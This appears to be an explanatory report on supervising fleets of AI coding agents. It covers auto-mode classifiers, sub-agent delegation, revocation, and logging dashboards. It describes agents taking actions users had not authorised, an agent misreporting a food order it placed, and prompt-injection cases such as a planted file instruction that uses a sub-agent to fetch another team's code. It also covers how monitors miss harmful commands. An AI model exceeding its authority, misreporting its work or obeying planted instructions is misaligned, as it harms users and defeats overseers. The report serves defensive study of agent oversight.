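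Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the newest public versions on July 17, 2026, against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs made 10 attempts at each of 72 scenarios, in which a successful attack could lead to a data leak or fraud. The Claude models tested in auto mode were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
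| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, prompts bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The test provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Auto-review made a bigger measurable difference, cutting successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. The comparison between the companies is also limited because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in their official browser extensions. OpenAI also released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic acknowledged that the newer version could change the results.

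The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, were repeats of 72 scenarios, and zero successes in 72 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Simon Willison, who writes about AI and software, called these big claims and said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a security researcher later reported a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode, and Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort measure and that isolation and network limits are the real boundary.

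### The test with an 81% miss rate

An independent test from April 2026 produced a much worse figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a benchmark of 128 requests in which the goal is clear but the limits are vague. Each asks the agent to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove old build files. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many things the action could affect and how risky the environment is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried them out in auto mode and took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus then judged whether the user had authorised each action, and people checked its judgments.

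The published rates and totals imply these counts for the 142 unauthorised actions:

| Route | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that the classifier checked | 27 | 64 |
| Edits inside the project, which it doesn't check | 0 | 51 |
| Total | 27 | 115 |

File edits account for only about 11 points of the 64-point gap between this result and Anthropic's 17%. In the test, the usual command-line tool was sometimes missing, so agents instead edited the files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode allowed these edits because the files were inside the project. Agents often did this when removing old build files, and the miss rate for that task was 92.9%.

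The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The main reason is probably the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person had already noticed a problem. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together, which makes consent hard to judge, and misreading consent was already the classifier's main weakness.

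The classifier also seems to have relied on how alarming an action looked. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions in the requests with the narrowest reach and 77.6% in those with the widest, so it can easily miss an inconspicuous mistake with one wrong target. It also blocked more harmless actions when the environment was riskier, and false positives rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to workload. More than half of the actions in their test were unauthorised, and that share should be far lower in an ordinary night's work. The 81% shows the risk of vague instructions and is not an estimate for the retailer's whole fleet. Vague instructions are common, however. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, found that several agents and models acted on the wrong targets or went too far when harmless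 requests left out details.

### Commands that hide what they do

A classifier may also fail because a command's text doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. In the test, auto mode allowed the command, which migrated the database but also deleted three tables.

Wu and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so their results don't measure how well Anthropic's own models perform. Of 682 tasks with various dangers, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without approval in a different harness. For 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%.

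Their alternative, Caper, runs the command before deciding about it:

1. It saves a copy of the sandbox's state.
2. It runs the command with the network switched off and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed, which secrets it read and which hosts it tried to reach.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason.

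In the migration, Caper blocked the command because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, using the same models, the rate of harm on the hidden-danger tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

The extra evidence also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. In the main version of Caper, which runs outside Claude Code, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had no report of effects and 1.0% when it had one. The median approval took 3.2 seconds.

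This could help the billing agent if its test database is inside the sandbox. It would be less useful for a live database on another machine, because Caper can't undo changes outside the sandbox. With the network off, the command would fail to connect, although the report would still show the host it tried to reach. An attacker could also write a tool that behaves well in the trial and does damage later. Wu and colleagues did not test such attacks.

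### Which decisions to keep for people

Customers who use auto mode still make some decisions themselves. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous deletion commands outright, and one engineer let an agent work from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. with such limits in place.

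The retailer could likewise require a person's approval only for a few irreversible actions, such as changing live customer records, and let the classifier handle the rest. If someone is on call overnight, a few requests would be much easier to handle than 4,320. An engineer could also read the 50 plans before leaving, while vague instructions are still easy to clarify.

Fewer prompts may not be enough, though, since the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompts should probably also be more informative. At 2:14, the person on call could easily approve a line of database code without noticing its target. The mistake would be much easier to spot if the request named the live database, gave the number of customer records affected and showed whether a recent backup exists.

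## Delegating access to sub-agents and revoking it

When its tests fail, the billing agent may start a sub-agent to examine the database while the billing agent keeps working on the code. The sub-agent needs its own access. If the work goes wrong, the person on call has to revoke both agents' access and deal with any jobs they have started elsewhere.

### How authority passes to a sub-agent

Suppose the engineer may change both the live shop database and the test copies. The engineer gives the billing agent write access to one test database, and the billing agent lets its sub-agent read that database's table definitions. Each delegation may narrow access but never widen it. If A(x) is the set of operations that x may perform, the rule is A(sub-agent) ⊆ A(agent) ⊆ A(engineer). This prevents a misled agent from creating a sub-agent with more access than it has itself.

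*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep data and permissions between tasks, lists "scope non-expansion" among five properties that such agents should preserve. The harness or the service that issues credentials has to enforce this rule, because telling a sub-agent only to read does not remove its ability to write.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* shows how far Claude Managed Agents follows the rule. A developer can list saved agents for the main agent to call, and the main agent can also define new ones as it works. These new agents get the main agent's tools and connections. The developer can't give them fewer, but can turn off the main agent's ability to define agents, which is on by default.

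A saved agent has its own list of tools, which may be shorter or longer than the main agent's. In Anthropic's example, the lead agent isn't connected to GitHub, but the researcher it delegates to is. The researcher's authority comes from the developer who configured both agents, so it can exceed the lead agent's without exceeding the developer's. The lead agent can now get things from GitHub by asking the researcher.

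All agents in a session also share one sandbox, its files and the vault's credentials. A sub-agent with a shell could therefore overwrite the main agent's work, even if it was only assigned to review that work.

Sub-agents cannot delegate further, and a session can hold at most 25 of them at a time, so the retailer's 50 sessions could have 1,250 sub-agents in total. The 25-agent limit excludes workflow runs, in which the agent writes a program that runs many more agents in the background. Permission policies cover the tools those agents call but not the decision to start a run. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, runs a check when an agent starts a sub-agent.

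### The confused deputy

In the confused deputy problem, a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Sub-agents make this more likely because an agent with fewer permissions can send requests to one with more.

Suppose the billing agent has no GitHub access, but its researcher can read all the retailer's private repositories. An instruction planted in a file tells the billing agent to ask the researcher for another team's code. The researcher fetches the code and returns it. Nobody stole a credential, and the researcher stayed within its own scope.

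One remedy is to send the requester's identity along with the sub-agent's and allow only actions that both are permitted to take. The billing agent is not allowed to read the other team's repository, so the request fails. This works only if every request includes the requester's identity. If GitHub receives only the researcher's token, it cannot apply the billing agent's limits.

An application can cause a similar confusion when it passes on a customer's words. Under the `auto` policy in Claude Managed Agents, the server treats messages from the developer's application as evidence of what the developer wants, so customer text relayed in one of those messages can lead the server to allow a tool call. Claude Platform Docs therefore recommends requiring approval for any tool that the customer should not run without review. The server doesn't infer consent from web pages, tool results or messages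 between agents, so text planted there can't authorise a call in the same way.

### Choosing a sub-agent's permissions

Narrowing access requires someone to work out what each subtask needs. A record of past work is a poor guide, because it shows which files a sub-agent opened but not which ones it had to open. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gets this information from agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of job. The method trains a model as follows:

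1. A model turns a skill into a concrete task and a step-by-step procedure. The procedure lists the files and tools that each step needs.
2. A teacher agent follows the procedure and delegates some steps. It gives each sub-agent a set of files and a set of tools, and the environment enforces those limits.
3. A model acting as judge checks each run without seeing the procedure. It rejects runs that failed the task or broke the access limits, among other faults.
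4. The researchers remove the procedure and train a smaller model on the remaining runs, so that it learns to work out permissions from the task alone.

The judge kept 2,871 of 4,413 runs. Two trained models were then tested on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark in which a main agent must create and manage sub-agents. Precision here is the share of granted access that the subtask needed.

| Model | Tool precision | File precision | Tasks completed |
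|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

Both models became more precise and finished more tasks, so they did not gain precision simply by withholding access. Training the larger model on an existing dataset about collaboration lowered its file precision to 22.4%, and training it on one about tool use lowered it to 24.1%. The gains therefore probably came from the information about permissions, not from the extra training in itself.

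Even after training, about 40% of the file access that the larger model granted was unnecessary. The training examples also depend on one model, GLM-5.2, which wrote the procedures and judged the runs. GPT-6 Sol agreed with its verdicts on 91 of 100 sampled runs, but that doesn't show the procedures listed the right files. The retailer could let such a model propose a sub-agent's access and have the harness refuse any access outside the billing agent's own limits.

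### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

Checking each agent's permissions separately can miss dangers that come from combining them. Suppose the billing agent may write code and a test report but may not release anything, while a release agent may read test reports and approve releases but may not edit code. Each set of permissions is sensible on its own, but together they let a mistaken or redirected billing agent write a report that gets its own faulty code released.

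Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents start:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree of divisions and subdivisions, and list each agent's permissions.
2. Find the pairs of agents that can affect each other. One may be able to write something that the other reads, or the two may be able to exchange messages. Messages count in both directions, because a sub-agent's answer can carry planted text back to the agent that asked.
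3. For each pair, measure how far apart in the company their permissions reach.
4. Draw an arrow from one agent to the other if that distance meets a threshold the company has chosen.
5. Follow the arrows, including chains through several agents, and look for forbidden patterns.

The distance between two permissions on different resources is F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth in the tree of the smallest division that contains both resources, and F rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, the smallest division containing both finance and engineering is one level below the top, so a sensitive resource in one is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, from a sensitive resource in the other. Two resources in the same part of finance are about 0.014 apart. The example sets the threshold at the distance between finance and engineering.

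Parisel tests for three patterns:

- An agent that can approve access influences the agent that would use it.
- An agent that would use access influences the agent that approves it, as the billing agent does with its test report.
- A chain of influence connects areas that company policy keeps apart, such as customer data and public web pages.

The calculation is easy, since a computer would compare at most 980,000 pairs for 50 agents with 20 permissions each. The preparation is harder because a person has to classify the resources and record which approvals grant access to each one.

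The method may also miss the retailer's problem if the billing and release agents work in the same small division, because the distance between them may be below the threshold for drawing an arrow. In Parisel's example, one agent can send a decision to another, but the method drops the link because it scores only 0.014. A retailer whose 50 services all belong to one department would need a low threshold, which would flag more harmless pairs. Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company, so the number of extra pairs is unknown. The distance is also the same whether an agent reads a resource or deletes it.

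### Five ways to stop an agent

Suppose the person on call learns at 2:20 that the billing agent is changing the live database. Stopping the agent could mean any of five actions, and none of them does everything needed.

| Act | What it does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the session | Halts the agent's current turn | Background runs, queued jobs and all the agent's access |
| End the process | Shuts down a program on one machine | Jobs and credentials on other machines |
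| Change the policy | Blocks some future calls | Calls already accepted, and sessions the change does not reach |
| Revoke the token | Makes a service refuse new requests that use it | Other tokens derived from it, and work the service has accepted |
| Undo the effects | Repairs the damage | An agent that can cause the same damage again |

An interrupt is the gentlest option. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, it immediately stops a model response in progress, but a running tool call can delay it. The interrupt request returns as soon as it is queued, so a successful reply doesn't mean the agent has stopped. According to Anthropic's technical reference, an interrupt applies to every active agent in the session unless the request names one. It doesn't end workflow runs, which can keep the session active.

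The interrupted session keeps its history and a saved copy of its sandbox, and a new message restarts it. To close it for good, the person on call can archive or delete it. Archiving is better after an incident because it preserves the record of what the agent did, while deletion destroys both the record and the sandbox. Neither removes the vault, so the keys still work for other sessions.

Repairs should usually wait until the agent has lost its access, or it may repeat the change. Whoever makes them needs write access that doesn't depend on the revoked token. A backup can restore a deleted table, but some effects can't be undone, such as a stranger reading customer records that an agent has published.

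### What reaches a running session

If the engineer edited the saved agent definition at 2:20 so that the table tool requires approval, none of the 50 running agents would be affected. According to Claude Platform Docs, running sessions keep the tool settings they started with, and an updated definition applies only to sessions created afterwards. The engineer could easily believe that the whole fleet was under control when the change applied only to the next night's agents.

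An engineer can change the tools and policies of an existing session directly, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. The engineer has to interrupt the session, wait for it to become idle and send a complete new list of tools. The session loses any tool missing from the list. With 50 sessions, a script would have to do this 50 times.

The update fails if a workflow run is open, and interrupting the session does not end the run. Anthropic advises sending a message asking the agent to stop its runs, or waiting for them to finish. That may be adequate for routine changes, but it is a poor safeguard against an agent that is already misbehaving, because the restriction then depends on the agent's cooperation.

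A spending limit may help here, because it pauses workflow runs as well as the main agent. The engineer can add one only when creating the session, but can later lower it to just above the amount already spent, which should soon pause everything in the session.

Changes to the vault reach running sessions. When someone replaces a key that command-line tools use, sessions pick up the new value on their next call, according to Anthropic's announcement of the feature. For credentials that connect agents to tool servers, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says the service rechecks them "periodically". Replacing, archiving or deleting one takes effect without a restart, but Anthropic doesn't say how often the service checks.

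If all 50 sessions share a vault, one deletion can cut off the whole fleet. If only the billing agent is misbehaving, separate vaults are better because the engineer can cut it off without affecting the other 49. In either case, the engineer should also revoke the key at the service that issued it, because a copy outside the vault may still work.

If a fleet runs on a schedule, someone also has to pause or archive the schedule. Otherwise, the next run will start the agents again in a new session.

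### How many calls an expiring token allows

The retailer could wait for the tokens to expire. Suppose each token lasts 60 minutes, renewals are spread evenly over the hour, and the harness stops renewing tokens when someone decides to stop the fleet. The average token has 30 minutes left at that point, so if the agents keep working, they can make 50 × 2 × 30 = 3,000 more calls.

If every agent got its first token at 9 p.m. and renews it on the hour, the result depends on when the decision is made. At 2:14 the tokens have 46 minutes left, enough for 4,600 calls. At 2:59 they have one minute left, enough for 100. These figures are upper limits on the number of calls made with the token, because some calls don't use it. They don't limit the damage, since a single call can delete a database.

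Five-minute tokens would reduce the average to 250 calls, but the fleet would need 6,000 tokens a night instead of 500, and a fault at the issuing service would stop the agents within minutes.

Waiting for a token to expire ends an agent's access only if the token isn't renewed. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic renews an OAuth token automatically if the vault contains the details needed for renewal. Unless someone removes those details, the agents can make another 28,600 calls between 2:14 and 7 a.m. Revoking access is therefore much safer than relying on expiry.

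### What survives a stopped process

Revoking an agent's token quickly may not stop the work it has started. Suppose that at 2:10 the billing agent queues a job to rebuild the customer table at 2:30. It also registers a webhook, which makes another service act when some event occurs, and gives a sub-agent a token derived from its own. At 2:20 the person on call cancels the task, revokes the billing agent's token and confirms that its process has ended. At 2:30 a worker still takes the job from the queue and rebuilds the table, because the queue checked the token only when it accepted the job.

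Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define a stricter condition called root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, here the engineer's permission for the billing migration. The system is quiescent for that root when nothing can cause another protected effect by relying on it. Their protocol works like this:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of the grant. Nobody can issue or extend authority under that version from then on. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the list of jobs in transit between them.
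2. Each service installs a fence at the last point where it can refuse an operation. It rejects anything that arrives after the fence and relies on the retired grant.
3. Each service looks for whatever still carries the old authority, such as tasks, tokens, timers, webhooks and reservations. It has to close each one, show that its effect came before the fence, or move it to another valid grant.
4. Each service signs a report of what it found.
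5. A verifier combines the reports. Every job sent from one service to another must have exactly one recorded outcome, which can be acceptance, rejection or expiry.

The last step is necessary because a job can be in transit between services that each report being empty. One service may report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a job, and another may report that it has received nothing just before that job arrives. The job can then still run, even though both reports were true when they were made.

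Shared workers also make revocation harder. Suppose one test service works for both the billing and shipping migrations, and the billing grant is revoked. Shutting the service down would stop legitimate shipping work, but leaving it running might let a billing job continue under the shipping grant. For each job, the protocol records which grants would be enough to authorise it and which it is using. A job can switch grants only if the remaining ones authorise exactly the same operation and the system makes and records a new decision.

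#### What the certificate covers

If all the checks succeed, the verifier issues a certificate. The certificate means that the retired grant can produce no new protected effects at the listed services, and that the system has accounted for the relevant effects accepted before each fence. For example, suppose the ledger retires the grant at 2:20:00 and the database installs its fence at 2:20:04. A change that the database accepted at 2:20:02 stands, and the certificate has to account for it.

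The certificate does not mean that every agent is idle, that the migration is finished or that anyone has repaired the customer table. The verifier returns "not quiescent" when it finds work that is still live, and "indeterminate" when evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout cannot change an indeterminate result to success.

The guarantee depends heavily on outside providers. Each one has to enforce a fence, find every relevant piece of outstanding work, record which grant each piece relies on and report truthfully. The list of services must also be complete, since the guarantee doesn't cover effects through unlisted services. If the retailer's ticketing provider offers no way to check or block old work, the verifier can't certify the whole shutdown. Many ordinary services probably don't meet these requirements today.

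#### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, and all had the expected outcome. A late effect got through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in the one that retired the grant without installing a fence. The system rejected it in the two runs that retired the grant and installed a fence, after a restart, and when an old process tried to act. A separate checker accepted all 17 records and rejected all 44 that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

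The tests support the protocol's logic and show why cancellation is not enough. They used no real outside providers, so they don't show that a company could get its suppliers to take part.

The retailer can use part of the idea without the full protocol. Its harness could record every queued job, webhook, schedule and derived token that an agent creates, so the person on call has a list to work through at 2:20. It could also withhold the tools for creating these, since few migrations need an agent to schedule work for after its session ends.

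### Permission drift

An agent's permissions can become inappropriate even if nobody has reason to stop the agent. Permission drift is the growing gap between the access an agent has and the access its current work justifies. Ding and colleagues give the example of a stored credential that still works long after the user meant it to expire. In their survey of 435 works, they found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve such stored information than on how to govern it or give it up.

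Drift can also occur when the permission stays the same. Suppose the billing agent is allowed to change a database called "billing-test", and at 1 a.m. a colleague puts that database into live use. The agent's credential and rules are unchanged, but a column change that would have been harmless at midnight could now break the shop. A new model, an added tool or a planted entry in the agent's memory could also make old permissions unsafe.

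### Continuous authorisation

The alternative is to keep checking whether the agent should still have access. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that ties an agent's authority to the evidence for trusting it. A person sets the maximum authority, and the agent's actual authority can shrink or recover within that limit. The evidence must be valid and apply to current conditions. For example, a sound safety test on an isolated database may no longer apply once the database is live.

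Shajari's main example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If markets become turbulent, the system might lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations. Each change of authority gets a new version number. An order approved under version 41 may still be in a queue when the limit falls and version 42 begins. The worker that submits orders has to reject the old approval, much as a commit-time check does for a database.

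Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios in a simulated trading system, where a local gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. The scenarios also covered changes that should not affect authority. These tests are evidence that the mechanism can work in one setting, but they don't show how well a real system could judge which changes matter during a software migration.

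Mistaken judgements would interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the retailer checks each agent once an hour, and 1% of checks wrongly suspend the agent. The 500 checks in a night would produce about five wrongful suspensions. If each suspended agent then waited about five hours for a person, the fleet would lose 25 of its 500 agent-hours, or 5%. If the retailer instead checked every tool call, with the same error rate, the average agent would work for 50 minutes before being wrongly suspended, and only one or two of the 50 would still be working at midnight.

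Frequent checks therefore need either a very low error rate or a milder response than suspension. For example, the billing agent could lose access to the database but continue to edit code, and regain access when someone confirms that the database is still a test copy. Cutting off an agent halfway through a database change may leave the table unusable, so the system should normally let the change finish, or reverse it, before revoking access. If the change itself is the danger, as it would be on the live database, the system has to stop it immediately.

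## Logs and dashboards

A log records what the agents do, and a dashboard summarizes those records so that people can monitor the agents. To stop a billing agent at 2:20 because of something it did at 2:14, the person on call needs a record of that action and a way to find it among 60,000 others.

### What one tool call leaves behind

An event log lists what happened and when. Claude Code can send its events to a collector, a program that receives records from many machines. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it logs an event when it decides whether a call may run and another when the call finishes. For the 2:14 command, the two events might contain this:

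| Information | Example | Included without extra settings |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2:14:07 a.m. | Yes |
| Session | The billing agent's session ID | Yes |
| User | The engineer's email address | Yes, if available |
| Parent task | An ID for the engineer's 9 p.m. prompt | Yes |
| Tool | Shell | Yes |
| Permission decision | Accepted automatically | Yes |
| Outcome | Success after 3 seconds | Yes |
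| Size of input and result | 180 and 240 bytes | Yes |
| Arguments | The command that adds the column | No |
| Result | The database's reply | No |

Anthropic leaves this logging off until an operator turns it on and chooses where to send the records. Even then, Claude Code leaves out commands and results by default. This protects any customer data and passwords in them, but it also means the log would show that the billing agent ran a shell command for three seconds and not that the command changed the live database. If the retailer had replaced the shell with its own table tool, the log would not even include the tool's name.

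The retailer should therefore record arguments and protect the log as carefully as the data it may contain. Even with that setting on, Claude Code shortens any argument longer than 512 characters, so the record of a large file edit may not include the line that caused the problem.

The log also gives only a rough reason for each decision. If no person answered a prompt, the entry usually gives the source as "config". This can mean that a written rule allowed the call, that the session's permission mode did, or that Claude Code classifies the tool as safe. Someone investigating the 2:14 command could learn that nobody approved it, but might not learn which setting to change.

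### Traces across sub-agents

The parent-task ID links every event to the prompt that caused it. This is useful when a person types a new request every few minutes. But each of the retailer's agents works all night from a single prompt, so a search for that prompt's ID returns all 1,200 of the agent's calls.

A trace gives more structure. It consists of spans, which are records with a start and an end, and places each span under the one that caused it. Suppose the billing agent starts a sub-agent to examine the database. The trace would look roughly like this:

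```
Billing agent's task
├── Request to the model
└── Tool call: start a sub-agent
    ├── Sub-agent's request to the model
    └── Sub-agent's tool call: read the table definitions
        ├── Wait for a permission decision
        └── Execution
```

Spans from a sub-agent also carry the sub-agent's ID. They include the ID of the agent that started it too, unless that was the session's main agent. If the sub-agent reads the wrong database, an investigator can follow the trace up to the call that started it and see whether the mistake came from the billing agent's instructions.

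A trace can also show some of what happens inside a command. Claude Code passes the trace's ID to each shell command it runs, so a program that supports tracing can add its own spans to the trace. A script that rewrites ten thousand files could then leave more than one record, but only if its author added tracing to it. Tracing in Claude Code is still in beta and has to be turned on separately.

### Why the agent's own report is weaker evidence

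If the billing agent mistakes the live database for the test copy, it may report that it added a column to the test database. The log has the command that the harness ran, which may include the live database's name.

In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), an agent was ordering food through a web browser. Its text log recorded that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

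A log is also better evidence if the agent cannot change it. Claude Managed Agents, for example, stores its log outside the sandbox. Claude Code keeps a transcript in ordinary files on the machine where it runs, so a command run by the agent might damage them. Events that Claude Code sends to a collector leave the machine every five seconds by default. Later commands on that machine cannot alter events already sent, but a crash might lose the last few seconds. Administrators can lock the collector's address so that developers cannot send the events elsewhere.

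Even this log records only what the harness sent and what came back. If a script returns "done" after changing the wrong table, the log records "done". The database's log shows the change, so an investigator should compare the two logs.

### How much data the fleet produces

The size of the log depends on how much of each call it keeps. The estimates below assume that the basic facts take 2 kilobytes (KB) per call. The second and third rows use Claude Code's limits on arguments and content, so they are close to upper bounds.

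| What the log keeps | Size per call | Fleet's total for the night |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 2 KB | 120 MB |
| Basic facts and shortened arguments (up to about 4 KB) | 6 KB | 360 MB |
| Basic facts, full input and full result (up to 60 KB each) | 122 KB | 7.3 GB |
| Every complete request to the model | 2.4 MB on average | 144 GB |

The last row is so large because each request to the model repeats the session's history. If every call adds 4 KB to that history, an agent's 1,200 requests contain 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,200) KB, or about 2.9 GB. The same text stored once takes 4.8 MB. The 2.9 GB figure would be lower if the harness summarised older material during the night, but a log should still store each addition once instead of saving every request in full.

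At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 7.3 GB costs about 22 cents a month and storing 144 GB costs about $4.30. The machines cost up to $40 for the night, so storage is a small expense for this fleet. A service that lets people search the log quickly may charge much more.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) are more pessimistic. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, they argue that a bank whose agents sign up new clients could not practically store and process every model request, reasoning step and tool call. They give no prices, and their claim about storage seems wrong for a fleet of 50 agents. Processing is a real problem, though, because a person who spent ten seconds on each of the fleet's calls would need 167 hours to read one night's log.

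They also point out that the records belong to different companies that don't share them. The retailer's session logs may be at Anthropic, its code changes at GitHub and its server records at a cloud host. To reconstruct the 2:14 incident, someone has to get all three sets of records and match their timestamps.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend keeping more detail where the stakes are higher. They compare this with network security, where companies may record one packet of data in every 1,000. Such sampling works for measuring traffic but is likely to miss a single harmful act. At that rate, the retailer would keep about 60 of the fleet's calls, with a 99.9% chance of missing the 2:14 command. It would do better to keep the basic facts of every call, and the full content of calls that run shell commands, change a database or contact an outside service.

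### Claude Code's agent view

The person on call at night needs to see quickly which agents need attention. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* describes a view of a user's background sessions, meant to replace many terminal windows and a mental list of what is happening in each. The sessions keep running after the user closes the terminal but stop if the machine shuts down, so the retailer would run them on a cloud server. The feature is a research preview, and its details may change.

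Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes how it groups the sessions. At 2:14 a.m., four of the retailer's 50 rows might read:

```
Ready for review
  shipping     Opened a pull request with the new framework    4h
Needs input
  warehouse    Which test database should I use?               5h
Working
  billing      Adding a missing column so the tests pass       5h
Completed
  returns      Result: migration finished, all tests pass      3h
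```

A small model writes the one-line summary when the agent finishes a turn, and rewrites it every few minutes during long turns. Between rewrites, the row shows text from the session's recent output, updated at most once every 15 seconds. The user can open a panel with the latest output or question, reply there, or open the full session.

This is a good way to find the warehouse agent, which can do nothing until someone answers it. Agent view also sends a notification when a session needs input, so nobody has to watch the screen. The time in the row counts from the start of the session, so the user has to open the panel to see whether the warehouse agent has waited two minutes or four hours.

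The billing agent's row is more worrying because it looks fine. Its summary is accurate but omits that the agent is adding the column to the live database. The summarising model has to fit several minutes of work into one line, and its input may not show that the database's name matters. Like the agent's own report, the summary may also repeat the agent's mistake. A person who reads only these rows sees little besides the agent's prose, which auto mode withholds from its classifier.

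The status labels have similar limits:

- "Working" means that the agent is running tools or generating text. An agent that has spent three hours building an unnecessary workaround has the same label as one that is nearly finished.
- The "Completed" group contains finished, failed and stopped sessions. The icon's colour distinguishes them, and failures stay visible when the list is too long for the screen.
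- A yellow pull request number can mean that the automatic checks are still running, that the change needs review, or that the checks have failed.

Sub-agents do not get their own rows on the dashboard, so it shows the billing agent's summary but not the sub-agent examining the billing database. Sessions open in other terminals also don't appear until someone moves them to the background.

### GitLab's AI Governance Dashboard

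GitLab, which hosts companies' code, built its dashboard for managers who oversee many developers. The top of the dashboard gives total numbers of active agents, sessions and tool calls for the last 7 or 30 days. Below that, managers can see which projects have the most agent activity and whether developers use company-approved agents. GitLab wants to make "shadow AI" visible, meaning agents that do real work without any accountable person knowing.

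These counts help find an unapproved tool or a sudden rise in use, but they would not reveal the billing agent's mistake. For the retailer's night, the dashboard would show about 50 sessions and 60,000 tool calls whether the 2:14 command changed the test database or the live one.

An investigator would need an audit trail that links each action to whoever is responsible for it. For one of GitLab's own agents, the trail can show the developer's prompt, the model, the tools the agent called and the project it changed. The investigator can also download a copy of the session that nobody can alter.

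Agents usually run under a service account. Each event lists that account as its author and includes the name of the person who started the session in its details. Surapani and colleagues recommend this kind of double record, but an investigator who looks only at the author field would not see that person's name.

GitLab says it records every agent action, but its *Audit AI events* lists several conditions. The events come from the AI Gateway, a GitLab service that its agents' sessions pass through. A company that runs its own gateway must configure it to forward events, or the dashboard will have none. GitLab does not store events until someone turns storage on. For some sessions, such as scans for faults in business logic, GitLab keeps the timing, the model and the tool names, but not the prompts or results.

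Agents from other companies need separate setup. GitLab left them out of the dashboard in release 19.4 and planned to add them in 19.5. These agents run on developers' own machines, so a developer has to install software that sends the agents' sessions to GitLab. Agents on machines without this software don't appear in GitLab, and they may well include the unapproved ones that a company most wants to find.

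A background job sends sessions from Codex and Cursor, another coding agent, to GitLab every 30 minutes. If the retailer's fleet ran on Codex and the job ran at 2:00 and 2:30, the 2:14 command would reach GitLab 16 minutes after it ran. By then, the billing agent would have made about 32 more calls, and the whole fleet about 1,600. The person on call therefore needs a faster source, though a half-hour delay is acceptable for an auditor.

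GitLab can stream events from its own agents to a company's security system as they happen, even if storage is off. An automated monitor could read them there. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* explains that security teams cannot otherwise follow agents in real time. GitLab acknowledges that it has no metric for agent sessions that get stuck, so its engineers cannot chart them or set alerts for them.

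### Microsoft's Magentic-UI

Microsoft's Magentic-UI shows a single run in much more detail. Its agents use a web browser, run code and work with files. The screen shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and a live view of the browser. The user can click an action to see a screenshot from that moment, edit the plan before the agent starts, or take over the browser.

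Screenshots let a user partly check the agent's account. A user could compare the agent's claim about the food order with the picture of the cart, whereas agent view's summary gives no such evidence. But participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

Even a complete list of an agent's actions leaves out what the agent did not do, such as searching for an official price. One participant noted that people could check the steps the agent had taken, but could not easily tell whether another source would have given a different answer.

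### AgentGUI: finding facts faster

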